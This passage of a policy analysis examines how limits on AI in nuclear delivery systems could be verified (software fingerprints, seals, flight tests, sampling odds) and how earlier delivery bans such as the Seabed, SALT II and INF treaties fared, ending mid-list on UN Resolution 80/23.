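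The number of aircraft is a greater difficulty. New START dealt with heavy bombers, of which each country had only dozens. It covered bombers with a range above 8,000 km or with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, so most drones would have fallen outside it even without the word "manned". A treaty with a lower threshold might cover thousands of smaller aircraft. CNAS warns that the number of uncrewed systems in an area is hard to verify because they are generally smaller than crewed ones and easier to hide. Inspecting three weapons bays at a base would provide weak evidence about an air force with 3,000 drones, some of them in ordinary, undeclared hangars.

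The inspections would reveal the layout of the weapons bay and, on a stealthy aircraft, perhaps its coatings and sensors, but the host could cover everything except the attachment points and sockets. One expert told CNAS that promising to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft could also breach the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether particular ships, submarines or aircraft have nuclear weapons aboard. But under New START the United States had to tell Russian inspectors how many nuclear weapons each bomber at a base was carrying, and the inspectors were not allowed to publish what they learned. The policy would therefore conflict mainly with a public promise, and governments could avoid the conflict by exchanging the information confidentially.

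## Whether inspectors could check the software in a weapon

Two missiles with the same sensors and computer can run different programs. One might use its camera only to check its position on the way to coordinates that officers loaded before launch, while the other uses its camera to choose a target. A targeting rule would allow the first missile and ban the second. Compliance with a software rule, which forbids machine learning in guidance and targeting, also depends on the program. Inspectors can measure a launch tube or look for a cockpit, but to check compliance with either of these rules, they would need some information about the weapon's code.

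### Lin's argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin argues that nobody could verify such limits. He has nuclear command and control mainly in mind, but extends the argument to any military use of AI. It has three premises:

- Satellites can watch a state build submarines and silos or test missiles, but they cannot see AI work, which goes on indoors and mostly for civilian purposes.
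- Nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code that actually runs on it.
- A determined state can fairly easily disguise what a piece of code is for.

He concludes that an agreement of this kind would be "fundamentally unverifiable", even with very intrusive inspections.

Satellites cannot observe software being written or trained, so a treaty banning research probably could not be verified. But the targeting and software rules limit deployed weapons. A missile's software has to be installed in a missile, and other states can watch missiles fly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) lists radar tracking of test flights among the methods Washington and Moscow used to check each other. A weapon that recognises targets also needs a sensor to detect them, and an inspector could confirm, without reading any code, that a silo-based missile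 has no such sensor.

Lin's second premise is too strong in one respect, because an inspector who knows what is connected to a computer can rule out some functions. For example, a computer that receives no pictures cannot recognise a truck in them. The premise is also too weak, because viewing a trained network's code may not reveal what the network does. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, judge that methods for interpreting networks cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. This is a bigger problem for the targeting rule, which requires inspectors to know what a trained network does, than for the software rule, which only requires them to establish that one is present.

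Code is indeed easy to disguise. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, acknowledged that even clear, well-documented software can be very hard to interpret, and that a state might obscure or encrypt it. A 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice implies that no general procedure can work out what every possible program will do. But a treaty could restrict the programs it allows, by requiring the owner to write the relevant part plainly enough for inspectors to follow and treating anything they cannot follow as a violation. Lin does not discuss this option.

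Lin's premises leave out the most serious objection, which is that a state can change the software after the inspectors leave, as Scharre and Lamberth warn. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, accepts this, and his *Verification Is Possible* (2024) calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon could not attack by itself. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy might be just a setting in some weapons. Lin's conclusion is therefore right about a single inspection, which cannot show what a weapon's software will do later.

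### Physical evidence and code

The same objection is weaker against a platform rule, because platforms have physical properties that are hard to change. Inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked alike from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz use this example to show that nuclear verification depends on measurements that experts can repeat, and they know of nothing comparable for AI.

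Software can also be changed faster and less visibly than hardware. A state that wanted 100 extra bombers would need years to build them, and satellites could see the factories and hangars. Loading a new program into 100 existing missiles might take days, and satellites could not see the program. The proposed remedies try to make software changes slower or easier to notice.

### Opening part of the weapon

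Lin cites *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University that is more hopeful than he is. It argues that inspectors do not need to read all of a weapon's code. A drone, for example, has subsystems for navigation, communication, firing and other functions. The owner would open only the subsystem that controls a restricted function, such as the release of a weapon, and inspectors would assume that the closed subsystems contained AI.

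Inspectors would then trace every command that can enter the open subsystem. The weapon passes if the commands can come only from a human operator's console. It fails if any can come from a closed part, because AI might have issued it. The surest way to separate the parts is to have no wire between them. Where they have to communicate, Mittelsteadt would insert a checkpoint, a short program that lets only certain messages through. It might let a closed navigation unit send coordinates, for example, but not an order to fire.

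In a nuclear cruise missile, the open part could be the memory that holds the target. The owner could keep the maps and evasion software secret, provided inspectors could see that nothing in the closed part could overwrite the target. That would be good evidence of compliance with the targeting rule but no evidence of compliance with the software rule, because the closed guidance software might contain machine learning.

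Mittelsteadt concedes that the parts of most existing systems are too interconnected for this, so states would have to design it into new ones. That would take time, but long delays are normal in arms control. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and finished destroying its stockpile in 2023. Negotiators would also have trouble defining the open part of a missile, because navigation and targeting overlap more in a missile than in a drone that drops a bomb.

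### Fingerprints and seals

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. Mittelsteadt's example is the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words a common function called SHA-256 reduces to 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. With SHA-256, the chance that an altered program would happen to match a given fingerprint is

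1 / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷⁷.

To use this in an inspection, the owner would declare one version of the missile's software, and both sides would keep its fingerprint. Inspectors would later choose a missile, read out its memory, compute the fingerprint and compare it with the one on file. A match proves that the memory contains the declared version, but someone the other side trusts would still have to examine that version at least once to check that it complies with the rule.

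Inspectors who found a match would also not know what is in any memory they did not read. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Baker finds that an inspection system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that governments greatly strengthened it only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Software inspectors would need a complete list of the computers in a missile and the right to check that list against the hardware.

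Every routine software repair would change the fingerprint and require another review. A model that kept learning after deployment would have no fixed fingerprint, so a treaty would have to forbid such learning. To catch changes between visits, Mittelsteadt suggests a device that periodically recomputes the fingerprint and broadcasts it, but no navy would accept a transmitter on a submarine that is trying to stay hidden. Scharre and Lamberth also warn that an innocent update just before a conflict could set off an alert and lead the other side to assume a violation.

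A sealed processor would slow down software changes. If the program were stored on a chip that nobody could rewrite, the owner would have to open the missile and replace the chip to change the program, and inspectors would find the broken seal at their next visit. Software would then be more like the metal sleeves that American technicians welded into the B-1B bomber, because the owner would have to work on each missile separately. But the owner could no longer correct an ordinary fault without breaking a seal and explaining why.

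Inspectors could also look for chips made to run AI. Kallenborn thinks the lack of such a chip would be strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously. The same inference is doubtful for missiles, because the recognition program in the earlier example needs less computing power than many phones have. Mittelsteadt accepts that ordinary processors can run AI, though usually more slowly, and recommends searching for AI chips only as a first check.

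Another of his proposals uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that a working computer gives off. A sensor attached to the weapon would learn the normal pattern and report any departure from it, without access to the code. In research funded by DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, this method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. False alarms might be a greater problem than missed changes, because old circuits and nearby radars also alter the pattern. If the sensors on 400 missiles each gave one false alarm in 1,000 days (an invented rate), inspectors would receive a false alarm every two and a half days on average.

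### Flight tests and launch records

A flight test gives evidence of what a weapon does, however its engineers wrote the code. If a test target moves after launch and the missile follows it, observers have good reason to think that the missile can change its aim. If the missile flies to its original target, they know only that it did so under those conditions. Suppose a banned function would show itself in one test out of ten. The chance of seeing it at least once in five tests, the most that New START's exchange of flight data covered in a year, is

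1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

The owner also chooses the conditions, so the true figure might be lower. Still, a state cannot rely on a function it has never tried in realistic flight. Observed tests would therefore make banned software less useful, even if they could not prove a missile had none. This benefit shrinks if a conventional missile uses the same seeker, because the state can then test it openly.

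Fingerprints could make the tests more informative. Before launch, the owner would give observers a fingerprint of the target's coordinates combined with a random number. The random number would prevent observers from finding the coordinates by trying every possible pair. After impact, the owner would reveal the coordinates and the number. If they matched the fingerprint and the missile had landed at those coordinates, observers would know that someone had fixed the target before launch, at least on that flight.

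Kallenborn also proposes examining weapons after use. Investigators can recover flight logs and images from a crashed drone and establish whether it could receive remote commands. They will not recover much from a nuclear missile that has exploded, but states fire dual-capable missiles in conventional wars. In November 2022, British defence intelligence reported that Russia was probably firing old nuclear cruise missiles at Ukraine with their warheads removed. Such debris can reveal which sensors and processors a nuclear missile contains.

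Altmann proposes sealed records of human control. During an attack by a remotely operated weapon, the control station would record what the operator saw, the commands, the names of the operator and commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon would record when it fired. The owner would keep these records but give an international body a digital fingerprint of each one. Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, the body could ask for the original records and check that they matched the fingerprints. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station first.

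A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the owner took the fingerprint, and the times show whether the command came before the shot. Neither can show that the operator understood what he was approving. The scheme is least useful after an actual nuclear attack, when inspectors are unlikely to request the video. Records of exercises and test launches would be more practical. They could show that a person had ordered each launch and entered each target, which would support the launch-order rule, but they would not show how a missile behaved after launch.

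### Large training runs

Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns the training of the most capable models. Baker limits his lessons to models trained on thousands of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale development and deployment. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a set amount of computing. Data centres large enough for such runs are visible from outside and draw a lot of power, and a treaty could oblige their operators to keep logs.

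These methods do little to control a missile's guidance software, because training it can take far less computing than any threshold meant for the largest models. Monitors would also not learn where a model went after training. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computing, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. One of Baker's sample rules would require developers to make large models for autonomous weapons harder to fool, but a missile does not need a large model.

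The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also proposes protection for whistleblowers. This could be more relevant to weapons, because an engineer who installs banned software knows it is there. But whistleblowers in a nuclear programme face a very high personal risk. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, described Israel's nuclear weapons work to a British newspaper, and he spent 18 years in prison.

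### What a sample of inspections can find

Inspectors rarely examine every weapon, so their chance of catching a violation depends on how many they examine and how often they recognise one. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, ten of which contain banned software, and inspectors choose ten at random. If they recognise every violation in front of them, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 67 per cent.

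The product in brackets is the chance that all ten missiles they choose are clean. Now suppose that they recognise a violation only one time in ten. Each missile they examine has a one in ten chance of violating the rule and, if it does, a one in ten chance of giving itself away, which makes one in 100 overall. Over ten missiles, the chance of finding a violation is about

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 per cent.

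The table extends the example to larger samples. It also adds a case in which the inspection method has a one in ten chance of working on the banned program and, if it doesn't work, misses every copy.

| Missiles inspected | Every violation recognised | Each violation recognised one time in ten | Method either finds every copy or misses them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 90% | 18% | 9% |
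| 50 | More than 99% | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 65% | 10% |

Examining all 100 missiles with a method that usually fails is therefore no better than examining ten with a reliable one. Even this comparison assumes that errors are independent, as when a tired inspector overlooks a connector on one aircraft but spots it on the next. Software errors probably aren't, because the ten missiles contain copies of the same program, and a method that misses one copy is likely to miss them all. More inspections would then hardly help, and states would do better to spend the money on improving the method.

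Copying can also help the inspectors. A state would probably find it simplest to load the same software into its whole force. If it put the banned program in all 100 missiles, inspectors using a reliable fingerprint comparison would find it in the first missile they checked.

Whether a 67 per cent chance of detection is enough depends on the purpose of the inspections. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms control treaties for the United States, wanted verification to reveal any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Mittelsteadt adds that even a weaker method can deter a state that is unsure whether it would be caught. If errors were independent from year to year, inspections with a 67 per cent chance of detection each year would have an 89 per cent chance of finding the violation within two years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would not pass one half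 until the seventh year.

Nitze's standard suits limits on numbers better than it suits the targeting rule. Ten missiles with banned software would barely change the balance between two large arsenals, but one of them could select the wrong target and widen a war.

### Keeping the code secret

Inspections often reveal more than whether a state is complying. The openness that reassures the other side may also expose weaknesses it could exploit in a war. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who call this trade-off an important obstacle to arms control. Code is an extreme case, because an opponent who obtained a missile's recognition network could search in a laboratory for decoys that fool it. Every missile of the type would contain the same network, so one leak would affect them all. If the decoys halved *p*, the share of warheads that gets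 through, half as many would arrive, even if the opponent destroyed no launchers.

Baker is fairly optimistic about secrecy, at least for data centres. He points out that Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Unlike code, however, most of those bases were already visible to satellites.

One possible solution, from warhead inspection, is the information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and displays only the result. Transcend describes one that could analyse the gamma rays from an object and show a green or red light, depending on whether the object was a warhead. A similar device could read a missile's memory, compare its fingerprint with the declared one and show whether the two matched. It would prove no more than the comparison itself does, but the inspectors would never see the program.

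Both sides would have to trust the device. The host might fear that it secretly stores the code, and the inspectors might fear that it shows green whatever it finds. One way to test such equipment is to give it many varied inputs and look for responses that an untouched device would not produce. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that this method can detect two types of tampering.

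Cryptography may reduce the need for trust, since some techniques let a computer prove that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model. These techniques are slow, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a test in which proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds. Such a delay would be far too long in flight but tolerable during an inspection, and a missile's model would be much smaller. The proof would still not show that the model obeyed the rule. Companies are developing such tools for their own customers, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would be surprised if these became as secure as states require for arms control.

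Daley warns that secrecy and suspicion can reinforce each other. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which makes the other side less sure of its compliance. Opponents of the treaty then use that doubt to demand closer inspections, which deepen the fear of espionage. AI speeds this up because it helps inspectors draw conclusions from small amounts of data, including about things the host never agreed to reveal. His example is the 1963 negotiation on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

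Nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, according to Uppsala University (2026), which regards them as fragile. States could also agree a targeting rule without oversight, but each would then have to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the others were complying.

States could also start with claims that are easy to prove. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the term "demonstrative verification" for steps a state takes to show its own compliance without a treaty. The United States could open a Minuteman III missile to foreign experts and show them that it has no sensor for finding a target. That would reveal no code, and adding a sensor later would be harder than changing a software setting. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that Washington and Moscow inspected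 each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

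## How earlier bans on kinds of nuclear delivery fared

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that weapons bans tend to hold when they are both desirable and feasible. A state finds a ban desirable if the weapon's military value is low compared with its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and the risk of starting a war or an arms race. A ban is feasible if its terms are clear, armed forces can follow them in practice, each side can tell whether the other is complying, and only a few states have to agree.

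Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a rule is hard to maintain if a state can easily break it by accident. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany spared each other's cities. In August 1940, German crews who had flown off course bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and the restraint ended.

The evidence is a table of 44 attempts at arms control in an earlier paper by Scharre and Lamberth, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They began with criteria that the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof had drawn from similar history, then wrote short case studies and gave each attempt a brief verdict. By a rough count, 26 of the 44 held wholly or mostly, six failed, three were short-lived, three collapsed after years of success, and six had mixed or unknown results. Complete bans did better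 than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. Washington and Moscow did make complicated rules work, but only two governments had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. States complied mostly because they feared the other side would answer a violation in kind.

These findings are more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. Scharre and Lamberth test their criteria on the same cases that informed them, so a good fit is unsurprising. They also count a ban as successful if states held back, whether or not the agreement was the reason. The ban on weapons on the moon counts as a success, for example, though militaries have had little use for the moon so far.

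### The seabed

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor more than 12 miles from a coast. No state had put any there, and missile submarines could already hide launchers underwater and also move them.

The two superpowers still needed more than two years to agree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* recounts that the Soviet Union first proposed to ban all military use of the seabed. The United States refused because it would have lost the fixed sensors it used to track submarines. The final text banned weapons that no country had and allowed the sensors. A stand-off rule would face the same objection, since it would restrict drones that can now do some of that tracking.

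Moscow also wanted every seabed installation open to inspection. Washington replied that a launch site would be large and elaborate, that its construction would be hard to hide, and that no state would break the treaty for just one or two weapons. The final text lets a state monitor others' seabed activities with its own means, consult the state responsible if it has doubts, and then seek an agreed inspection, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Seabed Treaty Text*. Review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 judged the treaty effective, though it is hard to know how much it achieved, since no state seems to have wanted the weapons it banned.

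The American argument about visibility applies fairly well to large platforms but not to software, because loading a banned program requires no construction.

The treaty may not stop Russia from leaving a Poseidon torpedo on the ocean floor to wait for a signal. It bans "emplacing" weapons there, and Russia could argue that a vehicle able to move away under its own power is more like a submarine resting on the bottom than an emplaced weapon.

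### SALT II's forbidden systems

Article IX of the 1979 SALT II treaty banned a list of unusual delivery systems. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives the full text. Neither side could develop, test or deploy:

- ballistic missiles with a range above 600 km on ships other than submarines;
- missile launchers on the seabed, including the coastal strip that the Seabed Treaty had left out;
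- systems for putting nuclear weapons into orbit, or part of an orbit;
- mobile launchers for the heaviest intercontinental missiles;
- unusually heavy ballistic missiles on submarines or aircraft.

The article also banned long-range cruise missiles on aircraft if they carried several independently targeted warheads.

Only the partial-orbit system was in service. The Soviet Union had 18 launchers at Tyura-Tam, its test range in Kazakhstan, for missiles that would enter a low orbit and brake before completing a circuit. They could approach the United States from the south, away from its main warning radars. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but Washington had accepted that a weapon that came down before completing an orbit did not violate it. SALT II closed this gap, requiring the Soviet Union to dismantle 12 of the launchers and allowing it to convert the other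 six for missile tests. Moscow retired the system in 1983, by which time American satellites could detect a launch in any direction and the southern route offered much less advantage.

SALT II placed only temporary limits on the weapons both sides wanted. A protocol barred both countries from deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea, or mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, until the end of 1981. The United States deployed ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe in 1983, and the Soviet Union deployed a mobile intercontinental missile in 1985.

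In 1986 President Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations and announced that the SALT limits would no longer govern American forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That November the United States exceeded the SALT II limit on aircraft with cruise missiles. PNND's *SALT II Treaty* therefore overstates compliance when it says that both nations adhered to the unratified treaty throughout the 1980s. The treaty's list of banned kinds of delivery system fared better than this numerical limit. The 1991 START I treaty repeated much of the list and added a ban on long-range ballistic missiles launched from aircraft.

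START I expired in 2009, and New START did not renew these bans. By 2018 Russia had fielded the Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from aircraft. In 2021 China, which had signed neither SALT II nor START I, sent a glide vehicle most of the way around the earth on a partial orbit. Some weapons that looked unattractive in 1979 had become attractive again, and no bilateral treaty banned them.

### The INF Treaty and armed drones

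The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union both had and wanted. It covered all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspections continued until 2001.

The ban lasted 31 years. Scharre and Lamberth trace its end partly to China, which was free to build the missiles that the treaty denied to Russia and the United States. Russia began to complain about this in 2007. It also tested a banned missile, which came to light in 2012. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and withdrew in August 2019. American intelligence had found the violation without inspectors on the ground, but five years of accusations did not persuade Russia to give up the missile.

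Russia responded with accusations of its own, including one about armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it covered ground-launched missiles that deliver weapons. Russia argued that the American Predator and Reaper drones fitted this description. The United States replied that a missile makes one flight from a launcher, whereas a drone takes off from a runway, lands and flies again.

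Russia had the better argument about the wording, since the definition did not depend on whether the vehicle returns. The American argument was closer to the purpose of the treaty, whose negotiators had missiles in mind and could hardly have foreseen the Reaper. The vague definition let Russia make a countercharge, which it probably wanted more than a ban, since it was developing armed drones too.

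Another clause would have made the dispute worse. Once either side had tested or deployed a missile to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon, according to the treaty text printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987). On Russia's reading, once one Predator had fired a missile in a test, the ban would also have covered unarmed Predators of the same type.

### Poseidon and New START

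New START's negotiators tried to provide for weapons they could not foresee. Under Article V, if the United States or Russia believed that a new kind of strategic offensive arm was emerging, it could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body of the two governments (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2019). The clause did not require either side to limit the weapon.

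Russia accepted that New START applied to two of its new systems, the Sarmat missile and the Avangard glide vehicle, because Sarmat is an intercontinental ballistic missile and Avangard is launched on one. NTI, a Washington research group, studied these two, Poseidon, the Burevestnik cruise missile and two other systems to see whether the treaty or a later agreement might cover them. TASS reported that Anatoly Antonov, then Russia's ambassador in Washington, told an American audience that the new weapons were "not a subject matter of the treaty". He offered to discuss them in separate talks on strategic stability.

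Antonov's argument was reasonable given the treaty's text. New START limited intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, and a torpedo is none of these. General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators in February 2019 that the two countries should expand the treaty to cover the new weapons, which suggests he did not think it already limited them. New START expired without any agreement to include Poseidon.

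### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar steps eight days later, and in January 1992 Bush and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, each announced further steps. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) calls the method "unilateral-reciprocal", because the United States acted first and challenged Moscow to follow.

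The method was fast. The day after Bush's speech, crews at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases taxied their bombers away from the alert areas. By evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert, according to Koch (2012). The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and by then parts of the Soviet Union might have become independent with the weapons still on their soil.

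Neither side inspected the other's withdrawals, so nobody outside Russia knows how many weapons it destroyed. Both countries have since moved back towards deploying such weapons. In 2018 the United States decided to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for its navy, and Congress later required the programme. In 2023 Russia announced that it would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus.

Scharre and Lamberth leave these initiatives out of their table, but they fit its criteria well. Short-range weapons in Europe had lost most of their military value because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had made them look more dangerous. The withdrawals are encouraging for a state that wants to keep crews on its nuclear bombers without waiting for a treaty, but they also suggest that such a pledge may weaken once the weapon becomes useful again.

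### Whether bans hold only on weapons nobody wants

The history of earlier bans gives sceptics considerable support. The Seabed Treaty banned weapons that no state had, and SALT II reserved its longer-lasting bans for weapons that neither side much wanted. If only such bans hold, a ban on uncrewed nuclear delivery would fail once a state seriously wanted such a system.

Scharre and Lamberth reply that armies have given up useful weapons. Gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and vision and worsen their aim, yet most states have kept to the ban on chemical weapons. But they accept that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective.

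The INF Treaty is a stronger counterexample, because both sides had just spent a great deal on the missiles they destroyed. A state may want its own weapon but fear the other side's more. Let *u* be the value of a state's own weapon, and *h* the harm it expects from its rival's. A mutual ban leaves the state better off when

*h* > *u*.

In the 1980s, American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned could not reach most of the United States. Moscow therefore had a strong reason to accept the ban, even though it had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

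The same inequality helps explain the collapse. Suppose *u* is 4 and *h* is 6, so a mutual ban leaves each side 2 units better off. If a third country then builds the weapon, each side needs its own to match it. If that raises *u* to 7, the ban leaves each side 1 unit worse off. These numbers are invented, but China's missiles had roughly this effect on American thinking about the Pacific.

Bans on weapons that states don't currently want can also be worth having. Governments give up little by signing them, and a state that later wants such a weapon has to break or leave the agreement before deploying it. President Richard Nixon argued in 1969 that a seabed ban could "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". Most nuclear-armed states show little interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers today, so they would give up little by accepting a ban now but might give up more later. Poseidon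 is different because Russia has already built and tested it.

### Scoring the platform, targeting and software rules

The table scores the three rules against Lamberth and Scharre's criteria. It leaves out the number of states that would have to agree, because that depends more on who negotiates than on the rule.

| Criterion | Platform rule | Targeting rule | Software rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little military value lost | Good for uncrewed bombers, poor for Russia if Poseidon counts | Fair: little loss against cities, more against ships and mobile launchers | Poor: the loss grows as the software improves |
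| Danger that both sides see | Good: a lost or captured bomb | Good: an attack on the wrong target | Fair: the danger depends on the function |
| Clear terms | Fair: the text must deal with one-way craft | Fair: recognition and choice overlap at sea | Poor: "machine learning" is open to dispute |
| Ability to comply | Good: a state can keep a crew aboard | Fair: a fault might change a target | Fair: bought components may contain it |
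| Ability to check | Fair: good for craft without cockpits, poor for the B-21 | Poor without access to the weapon | Poor without access to the code |

The platform rule scores best, but the Reaper dispute shows that a loose definition could badly weaken it. Drafters would have to state plainly whether the rule covers one-way craft such as cruise missiles and Poseidon.

Negotiators could apply the INF Treaty's clause on types to aircraft that can fly with or without a crew. Once any B-21 had flown without a crew, every B-21 would count as uncrewed, and the United States would have to end the type's nuclear role. Inspectors would need evidence of only one uncrewed flight, instead of having to guess whether a particular bomber would carry a crew on its next mission. An air force could hardly rely on uncrewed flight in war if it had never tried it. A state could still test the software secretly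 or on a different aircraft, so the clause would make cheating harder but not impossible.

A twelve-hour limit on the endurance of one-way nuclear weapons would resemble the successful part of the INF Treaty even more closely. That treaty banned missiles by their range, whatever their warheads contained, and each side could estimate range from the other's flight tests. But endurance is harder to observe under water, and the United States has no equivalent weapons to trade for the ones Russia would have to scrap.

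The targeting rule has a precedent outside nuclear arms control. In 1995 states banned lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The ban defines the weapon by its purpose rather than its power or other technical details, and it has held without formal inspections. A treaty could forbid nuclear weapons designed to choose their own targets in the same way, so negotiators would not have to define AI. But armies gave up little in the laser ban, because they can still dazzle an enemy with a weaker laser. They would give up more under the targeting rule, because nothing else works as well against a mobile launcher as a missile that can search for its target.

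None of the 44 cases is a ban on a type of software, and a general ban would not closely resemble the bans that succeeded. Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a promise by nineteenth-century states not to use industrial technology in war. A ban on machine learning is narrower, but it could still fail if engineers found another technique that did the same job. Something similar happened after governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas in 1899. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the wording technically allowed.

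## Whether the nuclear-armed states would agree to a limit

Lamberth and Scharre's remaining condition for a lasting ban is that only a few states have to agree to it. If each of *n* states would accept a proposal with probability *p*, whatever the others did, the chance that all of them accept is

*P* = *p*ⁿ.

If each state has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing (*p*) and decides independently, the chance that all agree (*P*) is 64 per cent for two states, 51 per cent for three and 13 per cent for all nine nuclear-armed states. In practice, governments influence one another, so one signature may bring in others and one refusal may block several. What the nine signed, voted for and refused between 2023 and 2026 gives a fair idea of how far each would go. Nearly all of those commitments, votes and refusals concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or the decision to launch,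 and very few concern the weapons that would carry out the order.

### From a reported ban to one sentence

The United States published its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023 with a sentence on human control of nuclear use. It had removed the sentence by November, when it announced the first endorsements from other governments. The public record doesn't show why. Most likely, the United States wanted as many endorsements as possible, and most of the governments it approached had no nuclear weapons. Some of them also want the weapons abolished and would have been reluctant to endorse rules for using them.

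Washington does not seem to have reconsidered the promise itself, which stayed in its own policy. According to *Нельзя доверять интеллекту* (2024), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, Washington urged all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) to make the same promise. Talks on this never began because of the war in Ukraine.

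The deleted sentence would have done little to limit AI in delivery systems, since it was about decisions to use nuclear weapons. The rest of the declaration may do more, because it covers military AI in general. States that endorse it are meant to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which would include the software in a nuclear missile. But the declaration is not binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

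In November 2023, the United States and China seemed close to a much stronger agreement. Patrick, Magnier and Wang, in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, reported in the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, that the two presidents would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. The summit produced only an agreement to hold talks. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) found no sign that either government would accept a binding restriction, and added that American law arguably prevents a president from making such a commitment without Congress.

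American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024. That July, China broke off separate arms control consultations with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Kommersant calls an oral agreement. Over a year, the reported ban on AI in drones and warhead control had narrowed to one sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was still an achievement, because the two governments agreed on it while their arms control talks were suspended.

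### Resolution 80/23

Mexico took the subject to the United Nations in the autumn of 2025. Its draft became Resolution 80/23, UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the Assembly adopted on 1 December. It is not legally binding. In its four operative paragraphs the Assembly:

- demands human control and oversight of all NC3 systems, including those that use AI;
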